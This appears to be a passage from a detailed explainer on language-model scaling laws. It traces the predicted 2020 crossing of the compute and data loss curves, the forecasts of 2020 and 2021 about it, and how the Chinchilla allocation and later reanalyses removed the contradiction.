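To test how the value of repetition changes with scale, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of different sizes on the same billion distinct tokens. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion, which is the direction the hypothesis predicts. Yet the largest model still benefited from several epochs, even though it had only half a distinct token per parameter, not far above the 0.2 at the predicted crossing.

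The reason for the fall also seems to differ from the one in the hypothesis. Chai and Xiong found that a repeated token in the second epoch was worth 0.93 to 1.01 of a fresh token, for models from 59 million to 1 billion parameters. If larger models extracted nearly everything in their first pass, a second pass would be almost worthless. Later epochs lost value faster in the larger models. When the data grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs barely changed.

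These models are hundreds of times smaller than the one at the crossing, so a single epoch could still be enough to exhaust the data at larger scales. But the results make it hard to argue that one epoch nearly exhausted the data at a billion parameters.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, studied linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. They proved that, in a standard version of the problem, the number of epochs that remain useful grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Their language-model experiments, with up to 200 billion repeated tokens, showed the same trend. This is further reason to doubt that more data makes repetition unnecessary, although the proof keeps the model's size fixed while the merging hypothesis has both growing. The logarithmic growth also depends on a constant learning rate.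 If the learning rate decays suitably during training, the benefit of repetition stays below a fixed limit.

*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) finds an even larger effect for some regression problems. If the model is large enough, the error falls with a better exponent after enough passes than after one, so the gap widens as the dataset grows.

The most direct comparison of the two curves comes from particle physics. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers to classify simulated jets, sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They measured the best loss from repeated training on datasets of different sizes, as in L(D), and compared it with the one-pass loss of an infinitely large model, extrapolated from a fit to smaller models. The two curves had the same floor and nearly the same exponent.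 Repeating the data was equivalent to enlarging the dataset by a roughly constant factor, so the curves ran parallel instead of merging.

If language models behave like the jet classifiers, even an infinitely large model's loss would stay above L(D) after one pass through the data. The compute-optimal curve would then have to bend before the predicted crossing and would never join L(D). However, results from jet classification may not carry over to language modelling, and the one-pass curve depends on the fitted formula holding for infinitely large models.

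## What did people in 2020 and 2021 think would happen at the crossing?

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues described the crossing as "still many orders of magnitude away in both compute and model size". By the end of May, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, whose training used about a third of the compute at which the curves were predicted to cross. This made it a practical question whether language models were about to stop improving. People disagreed, partly because the crossing can be interpreted in three ways and discussions often didn't distinguish between them.

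### Breakdown, reallocation or ceiling

The most modest reading is that at least one of the fitted laws breaks down at or before the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues call this the most obvious interpretation, and it follows almost directly from the arithmetic. It doesn't specify which law fails or what happens to the loss afterwards.

A second reading is that the data law continues to hold but the best allocation of compute changes, so that extra compute should go mainly into training on more text instead of larger models. The one-epoch hypothesis of Henighan and colleagues implies this. Progress would continue, but only as fast as developers could find text.

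The boldest interpretation, which Kaplan and colleagues offer as a conjecture, is that Transformers reach their maximum performance at the crossing. A slowly growing dataset is enough for models up to size N*, but larger models need data to grow much faster. The researchers suggest this might be because the model has already extracted all the reliable information in natural language text. The loss would then level off at or before L*, about 1.7 nats. They add that even a small further drop towards the floor could greatly improve quality, so a flat loss curve would not necessarily mean that models had stopped improving.

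Unlike the other two readings, the ceiling reading assumes that the data law fails too. That law has no floor, so the loss could not level off while it held, and the intersection of the two lines doesn't show that it fails.

The readings forecast quite different losses at 10^6 PF-days. If the compute law somehow continues to hold, the loss will be 1.33 nats. If the data law holds instead and developers keep to the 2020 allocation, the loss can't fall below 1.49. Under the ceiling conjecture, it stays at about 1.7 or higher.

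### Where GPT-3 stood

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) gives GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or 3,640 PF-days. How close GPT-3 was to the crossing depends on which quantity we compare.

| | GPT-3 | Crossing as published | Crossing as recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (PF-days) | 3,640 | 10^4 | 1.1 × 10^4 |
| Parameters | 1.75 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^12 |
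| Tokens | 3.0 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^11 |
| Loss (nats per token) | 1.73 | 1.7 | 1.67 |

GPT-3 had about a sixth as many parameters as a model at the crossing, but it processed more tokens than a model would at the recalculated crossing. This is because OpenAI did not follow the 2020 rule exactly. For the same compute, used at the critical batch size, the rule gives a model of about 310 billion parameters trained on 170 billion tokens.

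C* is a minimum compute, so strictly GPT-3's compute should also be corrected for batch size. GPT-3 used batches of 3.2 million tokens, and the 2020 formula puts the critical batch size at its loss at about 15 million tokens. The run would therefore have wasted only about a sixth of its compute, so its minimum compute would be roughly 3,000 PF-days.

The loss of 1.73 comes from the trend fitted to the GPT-3 models, L = 2.57 × C^-0.048, with C in PF-days. Henighan and colleagues report the same law in a different form. The original compute law gives 1.76 nats for the same budget. Brown and colleagues had extended the trend by two orders of magnitude and seen "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law".

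If the crossing marks a breakdown of the trend, a model still on the trend at 3,640 PF-days makes a crossing at the bottom of Kaplan and colleagues' range of 10^3 to 10^5 PF-days unlikely, but it is little evidence against one higher in the range.

### The exchange of July 2020

In *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), machine learning researcher Andy Jones argued that companies could already afford to build far more powerful systems than anyone had built. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off projects 100 times larger within months, but noted that the scaling laws might break down at around 10,000 PF-days of compute, far less than the large technology companies could pay for.

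Jones was less worried about data. Jones estimated that a model using 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. The estimate assumes that data grows with the square root of compute, which is close to the rule for avoiding overfitting (C^0.54). Under the compute-optimal rule (C^0.27), the same model would use only about 2 trillion tokens. The conflict between these two rules is part of the contradiction at the crossing, so Jones had in effect already adopted the reallocation reading by choosing the faster-growing one.

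One commenter on the post asked whether GPT-3 was already almost at the theoretical limit. The commenter cited nostalgebraist, who had argued this on a blog, and compared GPT-3's 3,600 PF-days of compute with the 10,000 at the crossing. The commenter added that this did not make Jones wrong, since a company could still train a radically larger model, but that the limit would be the supply of data, not compute.

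Jones found it strange that nobody else had picked up on the point, and suspected a misunderstanding. Jones guessed that the limit came from the length of the 1,024-token passages in the 2020 experiments, and that models given longer passages could go beyond it.

Passage length probably matters, but it can't explain the contradiction, because both laws came from models that read 1,024 tokens at a time. Longer passages give a model more context for each prediction, which should lower both curves, and the crossing moves only if one curve drops more than the other. GPT-3's longer passages and different text together changed the loss by less than about 2%. Even if that whole effect fell on one curve, it would move the crossing by a factor of 2.3 at most. A longer context can also make some predictions worse. Another participant pointed to an appendix to the 2020 paper, in which a model that read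 only eight tokens at a time predicted those eight better than a model with the same number of parameters that read 1,024.

Another reply was that the crossing was too vague to worry about, since it might come anywhere between 10^4 and 10^6 PF-days, and that it was more likely to come late than early because GPT-3 was still exactly on the curve. Both ends of that range are ten times the published values. GPT-3's result justifies raising the lower end, but not the upper end. The joint fit to model size and data is better evidence for a late crossing, which it puts at 2.6 × 10^5 PF-days.

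The same commenter wasn't surprised that a model could overfit within a single epoch, because web text contains repetition even after cleaning. Repetition does reduce how much a model can learn from a given number of tokens, but it is only part of the explanation. By Kaplan and colleagues' measure, a finite dataset causes some overfitting even if no sentence appears twice.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen made the fullest case for optimism. Branwen argued that the loss could still fall well below GPT-3's, especially since the extrapolation was uncertain. If the trend continued for roughly another three orders of magnitude of compute before "crossing over and hitting harder diminishing returns", the loss would reach about 1.24 nats.

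This scenario puts the crossing at 3.6 × 10^6 PF-days or later, more than 300 times the published value. The data law gives a minimum loss of 1.44 nats at that budget under the 2020 allocation. A crossing that late is possible, since one combination of the OpenAI researchers' own fits gives 3.3 × 10^6 PF-days, but it is well outside the range they stated.

Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. The mistake doesn't affect the forecast of 1.24, which was calculated in nats, but it makes the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 look about twice as large as it was, relative to the next one.

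### Nostalgebraist's forecast for text

Nostalgebraist returned to the question later in 2020, after Henighan and colleagues had proposed that one epoch becomes enough. The post *the scaling inconsistency* accepts the interpretation that developers would use less of each additional unit of compute for larger models and more for data. Nostalgebraist stressed that this did not make the general idea of scaling false, but identified the supply of text as the problem.

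GPT-3 had trained on about 238 billion distinct tokens. Nostalgebraist put all of Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, at 410 billion, and regarded it as practically all the text there was. Developers could therefore increase the data somewhat, but not by many orders of magnitude. If the hypothesis was right, scaling Transformers on text alone would not stay productive much past GPT-3, and a noticeably smarter GPT-4 would also have to learn from other kinds of data, such as images.

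Under the data law, going from 238 to 410 billion tokens lowers the loss limit by only 5%, from 1.67 to 1.59 nats. The pessimism therefore came from the estimate of supply, which was too low. Brown and colleagues got the 410 billion tokens by filtering Common Crawl for quality and removing near-duplicates, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They put the unfiltered collection at nearly a trillion words, or about 1.4 trillion tokens. If all of that were as useful as the filtered part, the limit would be 1.42 nats, about 15% below 1.67. But they had found that lightly filtered web text was of lower quality, so the supply of good web text lay somewhere between 410 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens. Later developers found far more text than that.

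Readers of the post debated whether developers could get around the shortage. One proposed having a small model discard text it could already predict easily, so the large model would learn more from each token. Nostalgebraist agreed that this could steepen the data law, but thought it better suited to video, which is plentiful and repetitive, than to text, where discarding material would make the shortage worse. Nostalgebraist also doubted that anyone could collect ten times more text that was still as varied as a general web crawl. Adding a lot of code, for example, might help only with code. The reader replied that GitHub, the main public repository of code, also holds arguments, instructions and documents on almost every subject, so a model could learn a lot of general knowledge from it.

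### Finnveden's change of scaling law

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden (2020) turned the reallocation reading into a numerical forecast of how much compute a successor to GPT-3 would need to do nearly as well as possible on standard language benchmarks. OpenAI had trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, so extrapolating from model size would have been misleading. Finnveden instead plotted benchmark accuracy against loss, extended those trends, and used a scaling law to convert each loss into compute.

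Finnveden did not trust the compute law, the obvious choice for this conversion, beyond the crossing, which the post places at about 10^12 parameters. Past that point, Finnveden assumed that a model learns everything it can from its text in one epoch. The joint formula for N and D then gives the model's loss, and its compute is 6ND.

To find the cheapest way to reach a given loss, we minimize N × D while holding the joint formula's value fixed. With the joint-fit constants, which Finnveden used, this gives

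D = 1,600 × N^0.74

L = 2.38 × C^-0.0437

Under the one-epoch law, a tenfold increase in compute goes into 3.8 times the parameters and 2.7 times the text, compared with 5.4 and 1.9 times under the 2020 rule. For a model of GPT-3's size, the formula prescribes about 310 billion tokens, almost exactly what OpenAI used. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by 9.6% instead of 11%. This difference accumulates over many orders of magnitude, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute under the compute law and nearly eight million times as much under the one-epoch law.

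The table gives the compute, in PF-days, needed to reach several losses. The last column uses the constants from the separate fits for parameters and data, which Finnveden tried as an alternative.

| Target loss (nats) | Compute law | One-epoch law, joint fit | One-epoch law, separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 5.4 × 10^3 | 1.4 × 10^3 | 3.6 × 10^3 |
| 1.5 | 9.3 × 10^4 | 3.7 × 10^4 | 1.0 × 10^5 |
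| 1.2 | 8.1 × 10^6 | 6.2 × 10^6 | 2.1 × 10^7 |
| 1.0 | 3.1 × 10^8 | 4.0 × 10^8 | 1.5 × 10^9 |

With the separate fits, the one-epoch law starts to require more compute than the compute law at about 5 × 10^4 PF-days and 6 × 10^11 parameters, which is reasonably close to Finnveden's figure of a trillion parameters. At a loss of 1 nat, it raises the forecast compute fivefold. With the joint fit, the one-epoch law requires less compute until the two laws meet at about 5 × 10^7 PF-days and 4 × 10^13 parameters. So with the constants behind the main forecast, the chosen law becomes the more demanding one only at a size well beyond the trillion parameters Finnveden gave.

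Finnveden recognized that the one-epoch law was too optimistic for smaller models, which need several epochs. GPT-3 had used about six times the compute that the law required for its loss, and Finnveden took this as a rough upper limit on the error for larger models. The factor of six is uncertain, because it corresponds to a loss of about 1.8 nats and would be only 2.5 at the trend's value of 1.73. The limit also depends on larger models needing fewer epochs, which later experiments with repeated data only partly support.

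Switching laws changes the data forecast more than the compute forecast. At the prices Finnveden assumed, a billion dollars would buy 2.8 × 10^6 PF-days. A run of that size would use about 1.1 trillion tokens under the 2020 rule and about 5 trillion under the one-epoch law. Finnveden thought developers could find this much. Google's search index might hold 10 to 100 times as many words as Common Crawl, and the 40 million titles in Google Books might hold 4 trillion. Finnveden expected the supply to reach at least ten times the size of Common Crawl, and thought that developers would then have to use less informative data, which might make training up to ten times more expensive.

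Nostalgebraist and Finnveden accepted the same hypothesis about the crossing, but nostalgebraist thought text would run out soon after GPT-3, while Finnveden thought there was room for several more orders of magnitude of compute. Finnveden thought near-optimal benchmark performance would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and would more likely than not be within reach after five or six. Five or six orders of magnitude would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, but Finnveden expected better software and cheaper hardware to reduce this to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade.

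### A first deviation in 2021

In December 2021, DeepMind's paper *Scaling Language Models* reported a possible sign of the predicted break. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. The paper plotted loss against model size on several collections of text. The losses of the models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay roughly on a straight line, but Gopher's loss was noticeably above it. The researchers suggested that either Gopher was under-trained or the trend stopped being a power law at that scale.

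The 2020 formulas support the first explanation. According to the joint formula, a model of 7.1 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens would come within 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited text, while a model of Gopher's size would end up about 8% above its own unlimited-text loss. A plot of loss against model size alone should therefore bend upwards at the large end, even if every law in the formula still holds. The deviation also doesn't look like a general ceiling on Transformers, because it varied with the text. Gopher stayed on the trend for a collection of books but was far off it for a collection of summaries.

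## What did the compute-optimal allocation of 2022 do to the crossing?

The 2020 curves cross because the 2020 rule gives large models so little text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022) reported that the best amount of data grows roughly as C^0.5, not C^0.27. With that much text, the data-limited loss falls almost as fast as the compute-optimal loss, and the crossing moves far beyond any conceivable compute budget. In the loss formula the group fitted, the two curves can't cross at all.

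### Three estimates of the best model size

Researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models they analysed had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. They estimated the best allocation in three ways.

One method compares learning curves. The researchers trained each size of model for four lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 compute budgets, they noted which run had the lowest loss, and then fitted power laws to those runs' parameter counts and token counts. Both grew as C^0.50, where C is the compute budget.

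In another method, the researchers trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 0.07 to 35 PF-days, giving larger models fewer tokens. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the final losses against the logarithm of model size and took its lowest point as the best size. As compute C increased, the best size grew as C^0.49 and the number of training tokens as C^0.51.

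The remaining method fits one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens, each seen once. For a fixed compute C = 6ND, the N that minimizes the loss grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The researchers' fit gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

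The formula fit also implied a much higher ratio of tokens to parameters, about 70 at Chinchilla's scale, where the other two methods gave about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the disagreement to a numerical error. They recovered the size, compute and loss of 245 runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

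L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The refit gives exponents of 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens, and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. One of the DeepMind group's lead authors confirmed that the original optimization stopped too early because the group averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of adding them up. The early stop also explains the original, implausibly narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent, which would have required some 600,000 training runs. The refit is also uncertain, since its standard error for the exponent is 0.02 and the colour scale gives each loss only to within about 0.01.

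### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the new rule at scale, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The budget was about 6,700 PF-days, a little below the C* of 1.1 × 10^4 PF-days. For that budget, the refitted formula gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's actual values. The 2020 rule, assuming training at the critical batch size, gives about 485 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens.

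Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Its loss per byte was 3.5% lower on web pages and 11% lower on code. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%.

Some of this advantage may have other causes. Chinchilla used a better optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, and its training text, over four times as large, was more likely to include parts of the test sets. A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. At 12 PF-days, the group trained one model of 2.8 billion parameters, the size given by its own rule, and one of 4.7 billion, the size given by the 2020 rule. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

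The 2020 formulas did not predict Chinchilla's win. The joint formula for N and D gives a loss of 1.63 nats for Gopher and 1.69 for Chinchilla, although it assumes training for as many epochs as help, which Gopher did not have. The learning-curve law gives both models almost the same loss, about 1.75 nats. The refitted 2022 formula gives 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Only the ranking of the two models within each formula matters, because the text and the tokenizers differ between the two groups.

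### The old loss laws with the new supply of data

The simplest way to see the effect on the crossing is to keep both 2020 loss laws and change only the amount of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal run uses

D = 1.7 × 10^10 × C^0.5

with C in PF-days. At 1 PF-day, this is close to the 2 × 10^10 tokens of the 2020 rule. The two rules agree near the top of the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured and separate above it. At 10^4 PF-days, the new rule calls for 1.7 trillion tokens, seven times as many as the old one.

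Putting the new D into the data law gives

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 = 2.15 × C^-0.0475

The compute law is still 2.66 × C^-0.050. The slopes now differ by 0.0025, a tenth of the earlier difference. The two lines therefore meet where C^0.0025 = 2.66 / 2.15, which gives a C* of about 10^37 PF-days.

No run could take place at that scale. It would need 2 × 10^27 parameters and 4 × 10^28 tokens, and both laws predict a loss of 0.04 nats per token, which is implausibly low for natural text. The estimate of 10^37 PF-days is also very sensitive to error, since a 1% change in the height of either line changes C* by a factor of more than 50. The refit's data exponent of 0.487 puts the crossing near 10^26 PF-days. With any data exponent above 0.526, the data limit falls faster than the compute law and the lines never meet.

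The crossing still moves a very long way under these changes. Even if data grew only as C^0.40, the lines would meet at about 5 × 10^7 PF-days, thousands of times more compute than under the 2020 rule.

The 2020 rule for avoiding overfitting required data to grow as C^0.54. That growth would have had much the same effect on the crossing as the 2022 allocation, but the 2020 models were too large to process so much text within the compute budget. The 2022 rule makes the models smaller, which leaves enough compute for the extra text.

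This calculation is only an illustration, because its compute law, L(C), assumes the old allocation. If a different allocation is better, L(C) must change too. A consistent calculation has to derive both curves from the same formula.

### One formula for both curves

In the 2022 formula, the best loss that D tokens allow is the loss of an infinitely large model. As N grows without limit, A/N^α vanishes and leaves

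E + B / D^β

A compute-optimal run on the same tokens uses a finite model, so its loss is higher than the data limit by exactly A/N^α. Because that term is positive at every budget, the compute-optimal curve always stays above the data limit.

We can also work out how far above. At the best allocation, moving a little compute from parameters to tokens neither raises nor lowers the loss, which requires

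α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

With the refitted constants, the loss due to model size is always 1.05 times the loss due to limited data. The run's total excess over E is therefore always 2.05 times that of the data limit, and both shrink as C^-0.178. With E subtracted, the curves are parallel lines on logarithmic axes, the one exception Henighan and colleagues allowed when they wrote that two such lines must intersect.

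The absence of a crossing is an algebraic result, not an experimental one. It follows from any single formula for loss in terms of N and D in which a larger model always has a lower loss, including the joint formula of 2020. Kaplan and colleagues found a contradiction because they fitted the compute law and the data law to separate sets of runs and extended each law independently. The 2022 experiments showed that one formula describes one-pass training across a wide range of sizes and that, when the formula is fitted correctly, its best allocation matches the one found directly from the valleys in the fixed-compute loss curves.

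The constant E does not remove the crossing by itself either, because two separately fitted curves can cross even if each has a floor, as the curves for images did. A 2022 forum post, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, compared the pure power law of 2020 with the new law and its constant. A commenter added that the new laws apparently resolved the contradiction, and that people had discussed this at the time.

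The refitted formula also predicts what would have happened if developers had kept to the 2020 rule. In the next table, compute is the total used in training, and runs that follow the 2020 rule use the critical batch size. Each data limit is the loss of an infinitely large model after one pass over the same text.

| Compute (PF-days) | Loss, 2020 rule | Its data limit | Loss, best allocation | Its data limit |
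|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 2.18 | 2.57 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 2.17 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

Under the 2020 rule, the gap between the loss and its data limit shrinks from 0.39 nats to 0.01. The curve bends to follow the limit, much as Henighan and colleagues had conjectured, although the limit here is for a single pass. They had expected the best allocation to change as models neared the crossing, but according to the 2022 formula, models trained under the 2020 rule already had too little text at 100 PF-days.

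The small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. At 10^4 PF-days, the best allocation would reach the 2020 rule's loss with about a quarter of the compute, and at 10^6 with a sixteenth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) makes a similar comparison and finds a 1.75-fold reduction in compute for models on the scale of GPT-2 and a 4-fold reduction for those on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

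The better allocation requires more text. At 10^6 PF-days, the refit requires 15 trillion tokens, compared with less than 0.8 trillion under the 2020 rule.

### The formula covers only one pass

The data limit in the 2022 formula is not the L(D) of 2020, which allowed repeated text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models for less than one epoch and left repeated data to future work. (Chinchilla itself repeated a little. It went through its main collection of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, so about 1.27 trillion of its 1.4 trillion tokens were distinct.)

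No real one-pass run can beat the true many-epoch curve, but the fitted curves could still conflict. Suppose someone measured L(D) separately, with as many epochs as helped, and fitted it with its own floor and exponent. If that floor were higher than E, the extrapolated compute-optimal curve would eventually fall below the fitted L(D) curve. With equal floors, the same would happen if the exponent for D were smaller than β, about 0.37. Like the 2020 crossing, this would mean that at least one of the fits fails before that point.

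The formula needs more variables to handle repetition. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) presents the 2022 formula alongside an extension for scarce data, which counts unique tokens and repeats separately. In the extension, each repeat is worth less than fresh text, and parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique tokens are also worth less. The original formula doesn't distinguish repeats from unique tokens, so it can show that one-pass training is consistent with its own limit, but not where a many-epoch limit lies.

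### Why the 2020 rule favoured large models

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between the 2020 and 2022 allocations to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. It usually rises during a short warmup and then decays. Nearly all the 2020 runs used the same schedule, which decayed over 131 billion tokens. Partway through such a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would be in a run planned to stop there. Using these partway losses would make training on little data look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed to the small size of the 2020 models, since they had seen slight curvature in the compute-optimal trend.

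Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 setup with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected its features one after another, using over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each step, and the model size that the RefinedWeb fit predicts for Chinchilla's compute.

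| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Predicted best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 setup reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Decay matched to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer tuned by model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 77 billion |

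The last layer of the network turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their counts, along with the embeddings. Leaving it out misses about 10% of the compute in the larger models that Porian's group trained, but about 90% in the smallest. The counts therefore greatly understated the size and compute of small models, which made the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

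The warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. For small models, that was at least as long as an entire ideal run. They had to train on extra text just to get past the warmup, so at low budgets the best run used too many tokens on too small a model. Above those budgets, the token count hardly needed to rise, and almost all the extra compute appeared to be best used for adding parameters.

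Optimizer tuning matters for a similar reason. With a fixed batch of 524,000 tokens, a compute-optimal run of a small model made only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size, and adjusted a setting that controls how long past updates influence the optimizer.

The learning-rate schedule mattered little for the allocation. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 with no decay. At these budgets, the best runs in the 2020 setup stopped before much decay had taken place. Decay does lower the loss, but for large and small models alike. Porian and colleagues therefore reject the DeepMind group's explanation.

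The starting exponents in the table are higher than the 0.73 used to predict the crossing because Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted for batch size, which lowered their raw exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian's group got 0.717 when it tuned the optimizer but kept the old warmup and the old way of counting. The published crossing therefore uses an exponent largely corrected for batch size but still affected by the warmup and counting errors.

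Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. In the DeepMind models, the number of embedding parameters grows roughly as the cube root of the others:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters, and the embeddings are the larger part below that. When Pearce and Song put this relation into the 2022 formula, the best N was no longer a power law in compute. Its local exponent is about 0.76 for tiny models, rises briefly as models grow, then falls and levels off at 0.51 for large ones. A single power law fitted over the 2020 range of sizes has an exponent of 0.74 with the DeepMind constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones.

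They checked this by training five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Results from such tiny models, with a context of only 16 tokens, would be weak evidence alone, but they agree with the algebra.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to parameter counting at small scale, but Porian and colleagues find that counting the last layer still leaves an exponent of 0.70, and that warmup accounts for much of the remaining gap. They point out that Pearce and Song did not consider warmup, and so reproduced the adjusted exponent rather than the raw 0.88. The Porian group's experiments are stronger evidence on this point because they roughly match the compute of the 2020 study, about a thousand times more than Pearce and Song used.

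Small models also distorted the compute law. In the refitted formula, the excess over E falls as C^-0.178, far more steeply than the C^-0.057 of the 2020 law (before the batch-size correction). Pearce and Song simulated losses from the 2022 formula for models of the 2020 sizes, left out the embedding compute and fitted a power law with no constant. They got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069, because the fit treated a steep fall towards E as a slow fall towards zero. Porian and colleagues, who included a constant, measured an exponent of about 0.1 in their own runs. Both the allocation rule and the compute law behind the 2020 crossing were therefore local slopes, which Kaplan and colleagues extended well beyond the sizes where they held.

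*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) offers a more charitable interpretation. In its theory, a model learns common patterns before rare ones, and the 2020 and 2022 rules both solve the same optimization problem with different resources as the bottleneck. That may be possible in principle, but Porian's group got from one rule to the other at the same scale just by correcting the measurements, so a change of bottleneck isn't needed to explain the difference.

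### How firm is the new ratio?

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the DeepMind paper's parameter counts differ from its descriptions of the models by as much as 15.2%. Three ways of counting the parameters all gave a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which changed little as compute grew. The researchers then altered the counts deliberately. Multiplying every count by a constant changed the ratio but kept it steady across compute budgets, while adding or subtracting a constant made it rise or fall with compute. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly equivalent to subtracting a constant, which fits the explanation of the 2020 error.

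The compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the training text and the tokenizer. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two newer collections of web text, with no clear trend as compute increases. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied the average number of bytes per token and found that the optimal number of bytes per parameter stayed nearly constant, so the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls as tokens get longer.

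A different constant ratio barely affects the argument about the crossing. With the 2020 loss laws and 10 tokens per parameter, the lines would meet at about 10^31 PF-days instead of 10^37. A ratio that changes with compute matters more, because it changes the slope of the data limit.

For code, the best ratio of tokens to parameters seems to rise with compute. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted 117 runs and then tested three allocations at 62 PF-days. The loss was 0.257 at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.254 at 150 and 0.259 at 424. In their fit of the 2022 formula, the best number of tokens grows as about C^0.62. Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.47 for code from GitHub, so the two studies disagree about whether the ratio rises or falls. Luo and colleagues used a more thoroughly filtered collection and many more runs, but smaller models.

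The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters can also fall as the compute budget grows. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of characters and found this for four of the notations. Data would then grow more slowly than C^0.5, and curves fitted separately to such strings could cross far below 10^37 PF-days.

Estimates for ordinary text also depend on the fitting method. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the practice of fitting parabolas at fixed compute, which many laboratories have adopted. The valleys are not true parabolas, so unless α and β are equal, the lowest point of the fitted parabola slightly misses the best model size. Testing a range of sizes that is not centred on the best one adds further error. The paper uses Meta's data for Llama 3, a model with 405 billion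 parameters, recovered from a published figure. Fitting parabolas to these data gave about 60% more tokens than fitting the formula directly. Because the valley is so flat near its lowest point, the paper estimates that this error wastes only 6.5% of the training compute.

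## Did loss leave its trend when models reached that scale?

By April 2022, developers had trained language models with more compute than the predicted crossing point, and they have since gone far beyond it. No published measurement shows the loss breaking from its trend there. But the prediction was about models trained under the 2020 allocation, and nearly every run past 10^4 PF-days used much more text than that allocation calls for.

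### The runs around 10^4 PF-days

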